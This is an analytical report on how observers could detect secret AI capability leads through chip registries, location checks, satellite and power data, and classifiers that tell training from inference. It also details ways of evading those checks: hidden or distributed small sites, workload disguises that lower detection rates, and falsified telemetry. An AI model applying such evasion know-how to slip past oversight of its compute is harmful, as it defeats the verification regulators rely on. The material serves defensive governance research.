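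Some improvements work better at larger scale, which may make compute a better proxy for capability. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If secret methods behave similarly, their owner needs many chips to benefit fully from them. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of a frontier training run.

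### Two firms with the same chips

Researchers combine the two factors by multiplying them:

effective compute = compute × efficiency

Suppose two firms each have 100,000 H100-equivalents and use them in the same way. One secretly finds a way of selecting training data that makes its training three times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 300,000 H100-equivalents, while its competitor's is still 100,000. The two firms' chip counts and electricity bills remain the same, so neither reveals the difference. To get the same effective compute by tripling its chips, the firm would have needed 200,000 more accelerators and space to house them.

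Tripling effective compute would raise a benchmark score from 50% to only 59%, based on the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated. How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast competitors improve. If the firm made no further progress, competitors with the same chips would close the gap in a year at 3-fold annual progress, about six months at 10-fold, and about three months at 60-fold. A firm that kept finding such methods could stay ahead for much longer.

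### Gains after the model is finished

A developer can also get more capability from a model without retraining it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three sources of such improvement: extra computation while the model answers, the tools and software around it, and special assets such as classified data.

Extra inference can let a small model match a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with four billion parameters that matched OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model, by combining many attempts at an answer. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that such methods sometimes use as much compute as a small training run, which would give a monitor something to measure. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference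 might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. But the same chips could be answering ordinary customers' questions.

Tools and small amounts of further training leave much weaker traces. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But techniques for building tools around a model spread freely once known, so they may narrow a lead as often as they create one.

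Special assets are different because very few actors hold them. A government could combine a commercial model with software flaws or weapons research it has kept secret and obtain a capability that nobody else can match, perhaps without additional chips. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as 1,000 times more pre-training compute would have. They add that outsiders can hardly estimate the effect of secret assets.

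Better base models still matter, partly because complex tools work best with them. *Beyond Training* reports an emerging view that training-compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but are not enough on their own to regulate AI. Training compute alone is also not enough to detect a lead in capability, because a small training run does not rule one out.

### Which advantages last

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives a mathematical reason why a lead built on compute fades on tasks with a useful ceiling. Suppose two developers start with effective compute C₀, and the leader's grows by a factor b each year while the follower's grows by a smaller factor a. If P(C) is the performance that compute C gives, the gap after t years is

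P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If performance has an upper limit, the leader's performance advantage eventually shrinks to zero, however much faster its compute grows. If performance has no limit, the advantage disappears only when performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The same skill can fall on either side, depending on what its user values. Suppose a task is a chain of independent steps, and the leader makes half as many errors per step as the follower. Both later reduce their errors tenfold.

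| Error per step, leader and follower | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 95.1% and 90.4% | 138 and 69 steps |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 99.5% and 99.0% | 1,386 and 693 steps |

The choice of model will soon matter little for ten-step tasks, but for the longest possible tasks the gap between models grows from 69 steps to 693. Extra chips may therefore give a lasting lead in running long research projects but only a temporary one in solving routine problems. The temporary lead can still last years, because the gap on a measure with an upper limit usually widens before it narrows. Even a tiny remaining advantage might be decisive in a contest where only the best model wins.

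Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give one measure of how fast capabilities spread. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. A stricter test, which required the open model to have the higher estimated score, gave six months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

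The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. More importantly for detecting a secret lead, the calculation covers only models with enough public test results. If a company's staff use a model for three months before its release, and an equally capable open model arrives four months after the release, the open model is seven months behind what the staff had.

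### What a compute reading can bound

A complete count of a company's chips can be used to calculate the largest training run it could have done in a given time. If OpenAI had used all of its estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at 40% of their peak speed for a single run, it could have performed about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a month. A larger run in that time would have needed more chips or better use of them.

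Inferring a limit on capability from an estimate of computing power requires an assumption about efficiency. If an observer is confident that no leading developer is more than three times as efficient as another, the observer can be sure that one has more effective compute than another only if it uses more than three times as many chips. OpenAI's estimated total is at most 1.7 times Anthropic's and less than three times xAI's, so the observer could not use these estimates to rank the three companies by effective compute.

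Chip counts are more useful for ruling out competitors with far fewer chips. An organisation with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to be 170 times as efficient as OpenAI to match OpenAI's effective compute. That exceeds even the 61-fold difference that Mertens and colleagues found among developers of smaller models, so the organisation is very unlikely to be training a better general model than OpenAI from scratch.

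This reasoning doesn't cover an organisation that gets its model from somebody else. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but that the model can then run on a single cluster of only a few. A small group that stole the weights of an unreleased model could use it without owning enough chips to attract attention.

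## Counting chips and finding data centres

To compare two developers' computing power, an observer needs to know roughly how many chips each has. The observer can follow chips from the factories to the companies that buy them, or look for buildings that use electricity and give off heat as data centres do.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well both approaches work. Their subject is treaties that limit AI training, and they start from the principle that inspectors must control any computing capacity large enough to break the treaty. This gives three sub-problems:

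1. Prevent uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip must go to a monitored facility.
2. Detect hidden capacity: inspectors must find the existing chips that are outside monitored facilities.
3. Prevent escape: chips inside monitored facilities must do no forbidden work.

They looked for the facility size at which the methods for each sub-problem stop working. As the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect detecting hidden capacity to fail first. Inspectors can count new chips at a handful of factories and then watch each chip, but smaller secret sites are harder to find. The eight proposals they reviewed pay more attention to preventing escape than to the other two sub-problems.

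### From the factory to the owner

New chips are easiest to count at the factory because the supply chain Barnett describes has so few firms. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI accelerators need. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every chip from fabrication to installation would be technically sufficient today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. But they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

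No such registry exists yet, so analysts reconstruct ownership from company documents and sales figures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It assigns 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. (The total matches Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so these are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.)

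Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips, to particular buildings in its catalogue of large data centres. Its researchers found candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, then used permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm the details. They looked only for large, visible sites, so a wider search would find more.

The 78% matters more than the 15% for detecting a concentration, because an observer who knows that a company owns a million chips can estimate its largest possible training run without knowing where the chips are. But the owner is often not the user, as the comparison of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI showed.

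### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the best-known method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server has an upper limit:

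d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time between signal and reply. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart but not two data centres in the same town.

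The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips, but as of early December 2026 it was not yet law. The version senators introduced in 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A legal briefing on Mondaq records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026 and that the Senate included a companion version in its annual defence bill. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed people who said that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the measure in the final defence package. Congress still had to release and pass that package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

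Eastland describes the current requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than location tracking, depending on how the Commerce Department defines it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

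On 30 November 2026, before the law required it, Nvidia said that neoclouds (companies specialising in AI chip rental) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia describes this as a program on the host machine that sends telemetry to a cloud service and uses attestation to check the chips' integrity. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the world's stock if each GPU counts as one H100-equivalent. The article also reports that Nvidia plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date.

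These measures are designed to stop smuggling. According to the researcher Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer, smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Location checks could therefore help an observer find hidden capacity abroad. They would reveal little about a lead inside an American company, because the Act covers exported chips and not those in the company's domestic data centres.

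Older chips are another gap. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that engineers cannot add location checks to many types of chip already in use, although Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100.

A chip can also be where it should be and still be used by someone the authorities want to exclude. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, where the chips would have passed a location check.

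### What satellites and electricity records can find

If chips have escaped the sales records, an observer has to look for the building. Satellites need no permission from the country below, and the most useful thing to look for is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. It fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, an unusually small building for large cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the clues fade as the site gets smaller:

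| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have such units |

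The estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones comes from a single study, which tested an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are weak evidence of where detection fails. A method that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit might be closer to 3 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not establish the smallest detectable size. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than published ones.

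Searching for cooling towers would also produce false alarms. About 3% of US commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have one. At that rate, a region with a million such buildings would have about 30,000 candidates. An analyst would need permits, power data or closer images to narrow them down.

Electricity records can help find data centres, because a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A power company would notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but couldn't tell from its size whether the customer was training AI. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mining sites also run continuously, and US officials have identified 137 such mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. The observer also needs the power company's cooperation, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear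 in the company's records.

Other sensors add less. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the site, so an outside network carrier doesn't see it. Vibration sensors have to be close to the building to pick up its fans and compressors, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a search. They may be most valuable for underground sites.

### How much a secret site would add

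Everything so far assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the owner is, observers cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents would need about a gigawatt of power, more than half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. They say active concealment has been little studied, so both figures are informed guesses.

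A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would still be small compared with a leading developer's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so the site would have about 6% as many. If OpenAI's computing power tripled in 2026, that figure would fall to about 2% by the end of the year.

The site could still train a good model. Rahman gives Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute as 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could perform in about 19 days. But the site's owner would have far less compute than OpenAI for experiments, later models and inference. To match OpenAI's effective compute, the owner would have to be 17 times as efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, that means being about 15 months ahead in methods. That isn't impossible, but the lead would then come mainly from the methods and only slightly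 from the secret chips.

A developer with a million known chips would gain only 10% by adding the secret site. Public estimates of developers' compute are too uncertain for a 10% difference to matter much. A secret site on its own is therefore unlikely to produce a lead in raw compute.

A leading developer would find it easier to use chips that everyone knows it has than secret ones. OpenAI could assign 100,000 H100-equivalents to a secret model and still have 94% of its fleet for other work. An observer might learn nothing about the model from the data centre's address, its building permit or a photograph of its cooling towers.

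Koopmanschap and Barten found that hidden facilities are the main weakness of their treaty, because inspectors work inside every known facility and can cut its power as a last resort. Without a treaty, a developer can build a secret model in a known facility with no inspector present. An observer can then find the chips more easily than work out what they are doing.

### Training across many small sites

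A developer might avoid the size limit by training one model at many small sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange results constantly, over links that carry at least 400 gigabits a second in modern data centres. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. Compression reduces the traffic further.

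Rahman simulated how far such methods could go. The scenario is deliberately hard for the developer. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the registration limit in the strictest treaty proposal in the literature. Sites communicate at 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than a data centre's internal links, while authorities search with satellites, power data and physical inspections. But the run can last about two years, because the treaty would slow everyone else's progress.

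Two losses make distributed training less productive than training in one building. The first comes from the sites' copies drifting apart and from compressing the data they exchange. The second comes from limited memory. A small site can hold only a small model, so at large scales the developer ends up giving a model more training than is efficient for its size. Rahman expresses these losses as

C_local = C_throughput × η

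C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips perform for the training run. The factor η (eta) accounts for the first loss, and C_local is the amount of training in one building that would do the same work. The factor χ (chi) accounts for the second loss, and C_quality is the amount of well-planned training in one building that would produce an equally good model.

For example, 34 sites could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With η = 0.37, this is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in one building, which is the European Union's threshold. If χ = 0.625 also applies, the finished model is only as good as one produced by 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP of well-planned training.

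| Training compute (C_local) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned training (C_quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25, as estimated for GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without operating a site large enough to register. That is a serious problem for a law that sets a threshold. The last column, equivalent training, matters more for a lead in capability, and it rises slowly. Going from 625 sites to 4,706 makes the hardware almost nine times as expensive but raises the equivalent training by only 75%.

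Rahman also writes that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's frontier models. The simulation's own quality adjustment makes this doubtful. The largest system in the table does the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-planned training, the same as the estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Better methods since then would produce a more capable model with that compute, but competitors have better methods too. OpenAI's estimated fleet could do the same amount of training in about eight hours. Rahman points out that the adjustment penalises models with moderate extra training too heavily, since developers often choose small models to reduce running costs. But the largest system gives its model 51 times the efficient amount of training.

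The results for the largest simulated runs are the least certain. The biggest real training run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than the largest simulated run. Rahman estimated the main efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies of the model. Under conservative assumptions about one kind of compression, the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site system falls by about half. The simulation also assumes that the developer can find enough high-quality data, which would be difficult for the largest runs.

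### How observers might find a distributed network

Satellites and electricity records would do little to reveal sites this small. At one megawatt per 1,000 chips, a 16-chip site draws about 16 kilowatts, far less than the smallest site in the table of cooling equipment. Its internet traffic can stay below 40 megabits a second, less than the capacity of an average American household's connection. Rahman rates the effectiveness of traffic monitoring as very low against both private groups and states. Even if inspectors found one site, they might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

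People and purchases are harder to hide. Thousands of sites need staff to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, because a foreign programme can't easily reach a state's staff. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks high against private groups and medium against states, because distributed training needs more chips for the same result and it would be suspicious if many chips stopped reporting. Financial investigators could also notice a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on accelerators. These ratings are Rahman's judgements, and nobody has tested them against a real network.

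Rahman also recommends adding a memory limit to the rule that decides which sites must register. A site with 50 older A100 chips stays under the current limit of 16 H100-equivalents but has three times as much memory as 16 H100s, so it can train a larger model. A memory limit would force a developer to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half.

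The 16-chip limit exists only in a proposal, so a developer hiding today could use larger sites and lose less efficiency. If each site had 5,000 H100-equivalents, half the number that Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliably detectable, matching OpenAI's 1.7 million would take 340 sites. At Rahman's prices of about $50,000 per H100, including servers and networking, the hardware would cost roughly $86 billion. The sites would also need more chips than the roughly one million unaccounted for worldwide.

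A state that made its own chips might attempt something on this scale, and Rahman warns that no single countermeasure would defeat a determined state. For a company, a hidden network would be an expensive way to get less computing power than its competitors already have. Distributed training is more useful to a company that already has large data centres. Rahman cites a study by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, which concluded that 23 large sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts, could train a single model. To estimate the largest model a company could train, an observer should therefore add up the computing power of all its known sites, even if no single site looks exceptional.

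## Telling training from other work by telemetry and power

An observer who has found a data centre and estimated how many chips it holds still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Workload classification means inferring from signals what kind of job a chip is running. Researchers have mostly studied how to tell whether a chip is training a model, because most proposed rules restrict training and allow inference. This would also help detect a concentration of capability, by showing how much of a company's compute makes new models and how much runs existing ones.

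### Why training leaves a physical mark

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During inference, the chips perform a forward pass, in which they push tokens through the model's layers to get a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For a model with N weights, the usual estimates are

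inference: 2N operations per token

training: 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token

A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it reads or writes, and about 6 × 10^11 for each token it trains on. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this extra arithmetic a fundamental constraint, because a chip that skips the backward pass can't train. But outsiders who don't know how many tokens a chip has processed can't identify training from the amount of arithmetic alone, because training on one million tokens takes about as much as running inference on three million.

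The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of other work, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Classifiers therefore have to use how signals change over time.

One useful sign of training is a brief, deep dip in a chip's power caused by the optimiser update, which Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They expect that memory speed limits the update, so the chip does less arithmetic during it.

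Power draw also follows a regular cycle when many chips train one model together. Each chip processes its share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before starting the next step. Their power is high while they calculate and drops by about 30% while they communicate, roughly once a second. Because the chips do this in unison, the power draw of the whole site follows the same cycle. When training on a single chip, the variation is only a few watts out of about 370. Inference has no such steady cycle because the mix of requests keeps changing.

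The exchange of results also produces heavy traffic between chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* relies on the difference between large-scale training, which needs sustained, fast communication among many chips, and inference, which needs much less. It names distributed training as the main threat to this approach because distributed methods reduce the traffic.

### Nine counters, read once a second

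Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier could recognise training from readings that every recent Nvidia GPU already provides. They used nine counters: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the card. Collecting these once a second doesn't slow the chip, and the readings reveal nothing about a model's weights or training data.

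The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window, and gave the statistics to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

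The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs that were not used to fit it. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (the detection rate, or recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. A version fitted to eight of the GPU models was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth, though the data used to fit it probably included most of the same jobs on other chips.

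The researchers then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier. In each round they designed new ways to disguise training, then refitted the classifier with examples of them. The 20 resulting families of disguise varied how hard the chip worked, reduced its memory use, imitated other software, or mixed training with inference. Once the classifier was fitted with examples of a family, it detected that family every time. A real evader might use a new disguise, so the more useful test is to fit the classifier without one family and measure how often it detects that family.

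| Kind of disguise, new to the classifier | Families | Average detection rate by family |
|---|---|---|
| Training spread over several GPUs | 4 | 99.6–100% |
| Training on one GPU, designed without access to the classifier's internals | 14 | 59–100% |
| Training designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | 43–87% |

The last row may be too favourable to the observer. The classifier in those tests had already been trained on other attacks by someone who knew how it worked. Detection fell as low as 6% with the earlier classifier, which the attackers had studied. An owner with a copy of the classifier could therefore hide training until the observer noticed and retrained the classifier.

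The largest test used eight GPUs in a single server, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on larger clusters to be at least as distinctive, because the chips have to communicate more. This is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it.

Their collection also left out some of the work and hardware found in a frontier developer's data centres. It had no inference service answering many users at once, and no chips designed by Google or Amazon. Its training categories did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and then adjusts its weights towards the successful ones. Chips may spend most of such a run generating the attempts, which is inference. The run might then resemble the disguises that mix training with inference. In one family of these disguises, the classifier detected only 87% of the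 windows before it had seen examples. An observer would particularly want to recognise these runs because developers now get much of their progress from post-training.

All of these rates assume honest readings. The owner's own software reads the counters and could return invented values unless special hardware prevents it.

### A sensor that belongs to the observer

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the owner's software by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recording the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier fitted to these recordings separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models not used to fit it. Since the two research groups used different sensors and mostly different workloads, their agreement is good evidence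 that training has a recognisable signature on a single chip.

They also tested four disguises. The classifier detected at least 99% of recordings under three of them, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. The fourth mixed small weight updates into a large amount of inference, and detection ranged from 48% to 88% depending on the language model. Adding a rule that checks for the optimiser's power dip raised detection to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest result, 43%, came from the same general kind of disguise, so a faster sensor may remove much of that weakness.

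The disguises reduced the speed of training by 28% to 69%, so a run that normally takes 100 days would take between 139 and 326. An owner who only wants to break a rule might accept that delay, but one trying to stay ahead of competitors would lose part of the lead.

Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. The observer records the jobs the owner has declared for the chip, and later checks whether the signal still matches. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was inference and idling. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between stretches of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

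The method depends on clean reference recordings. When Kimpson added enough training to make up 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one type of hidden training, with no indication that anything was wrong. If the recordings left out a declared job, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously whenever that job ran, an inconvenient error but one the observer would notice.

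This approach suits a treaty under which the owner has promised not to train. It would be much less useful for detecting a lead in capability, because a leading AI company would declare that it trains models and could then secretly train one far better than its predecessor without departing from that declaration.

### A rhythm in the site's electricity

The chip-level methods require either the owner's readings or a sensor inside the building. A meter on the site's electricity supply would be easier to install and protect, but it measures only the site's total power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether the once-a-second rhythm of training would still be detectable in that total. They had no recordings from a real site of that kind, so they simulated them.

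The rhythm is hard to find because it wanders. One overheating chip slows all the others, and a test that looks for a fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and his co-authors adapted a method from sonar that follows a moving frequency:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies in each of 23 narrow frequency bands, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second.
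3. Find the path through the frames that stays in strong bands without jumping around too much.

The score of a path is

V = (1/n) × [ΣLⱼ − λΣ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here n is the number of frames, kⱼ is the band chosen in frame j, and Lⱼ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that band's power to the median power of all bands. The penalty λ, which they set to 1, applies for each band the path moves between frames. A path that has an average L of 1.5 and moves one band in half of the frames scores about 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was about 0.91, and the best path through one simulated inference recording scored 0.73.

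When training runs were not disguised, the method detected at least 96% of them at that false-alarm rate, even when their rhythm drifted widely. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Ordinary electricity records that give a total every few minutes could reveal a steady 10-megawatt load, but not this rhythm.

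Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work done at each step concealed most of a run's five-minute windows. They tested two versions of this method over a full day, with a threshold that allowed about one false alarm per thousand innocent sites.

| | Version with the larger swings in workload | Version that hides best |
|---|---|---|
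| Five-minute windows missed | 55% | 73% |
| Runs detected within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs detected within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs detected within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to reach the same result | 267% | 93% |

The disguise requires extra compute because it makes some training steps much larger than is efficient. With 93% extra, 100,000 chips achieve about as much as 52,000 would without a disguise. If OpenAI had disguised training this way on all of its estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, they would have done the work of only about 880,000, fewer than Anthropic's estimated total of at least one million. A developer could limit the loss by disguising training at a single site. The 93% figure comes from a model with just 30 million weights, and it fell to 81% when the training settings were tuned separately for each method, so the figure for a frontier model could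 be quite different.

The simulation may also overstate how well an observer can tell training from other work. Its model of training follows published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and could not check it against real sites. They also didn't simulate large batteries between the chips and the meter. Such batteries could flatten the load without slowing the training, and operators might install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. An observer would then need a meter on the battery or closer to the chips.

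Sources other than training can also produce a regular rhythm in power use. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, large batches of model evaluations, and a GPU's own power controls. A power meter can show that something repeats about once a second, but somebody still has to find out whether it is training.

### One correct flag in four

When covert training is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose an observer monitors one million GPUs with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, and 1% of them are being used for covert training. The classifier flags 98.9% of those 10,000 GPUs, or about 9,900. It also flags 3.06% of the other 990,000, or about 30,300, so only about one flag in four is correct.

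In general, if p is the share of GPUs that are training, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| GPUs that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 296,700 | 21,400 | 93% |
| 10% | 98,900 | 27,500 | 78% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 30,300 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 30,600 | 3% |

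Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's flags were correct, but most of the runs in their collection were training. If only 1% of runs were training, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.1% for 90% of flags to be correct. An observer can lower the rate by requiring a higher probability of training before flagging a run, but will then miss more training runs.

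How much this matters depends on where the observer is looking. The 1% and 0.1% rows resemble a search for covert training among ordinary cloud customers. At a leading AI developer, the share of chips in training is probably far above 1%, so most flags would be correct but unsurprising.

For estimating a lead, the total share of chips in training is more useful than any single flag, and an observer can correct that total for known errors. If q is the share of GPUs flagged, then

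p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the classifier flags 31.8% of a company's GPUs, the formula gives a true share of 30%. If the real false-alarm rate at that company were 2% instead of 3.06%, the estimate would be 31%. But if the classifier flags only 4% of the GPUs, the estimate is 1% with a false-alarm rate of 3.06% and about 2% with a rate of 2%. The method could therefore measure a large training programme fairly well but would be poor at finding a small one.

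### When repeated readings help

An observer could take several readings of each GPU and flag it only if all of them indicate training. If the errors were independent, three readings would remove nearly all the false alarms. The combined false-alarm rate would be 0.0306³, or about 0.003%, which is 28 GPUs out of 990,000. The combined detection rate would be 0.989³, or 97%, so about 9,700 of the 10,000 GPUs that are training would still be flagged. More than 99% of the flags would be correct.

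Real errors are unlikely to be independent between readings. An unusual physics simulation that resembles training will probably still resemble it a minute later. Suppose 1% of the innocent GPUs, or 9,900, run such jobs. They would be flagged at every reading, and about half of the flagged GPUs would be innocent however long the observer waited.

A classifier may also make the same error on many chips. Ten thousand GPUs that serve the same model do nearly identical work, so a classifier that mistakes one of them for a training chip may mistake them all. If errors were independent, a covert training cluster of 10,000 GPUs would be obvious, since the classifier would flag about 9,900 of them, compared with around 300 in a cluster of the same size that does no training. But shared errors could lead it to flag just as many GPUs in the cluster that does no training.

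The published error rates come from fewer independent cases than the number of readings suggests. Rahman and Tajdari's main result uses 26,496 windows, but neighbouring windows overlap by half and all of them come from about 1,400 runs. Only 537 of the runs they recorded were not training. A type of job that is rare among those 537 could have a much higher false-alarm rate than the published 3.06%.

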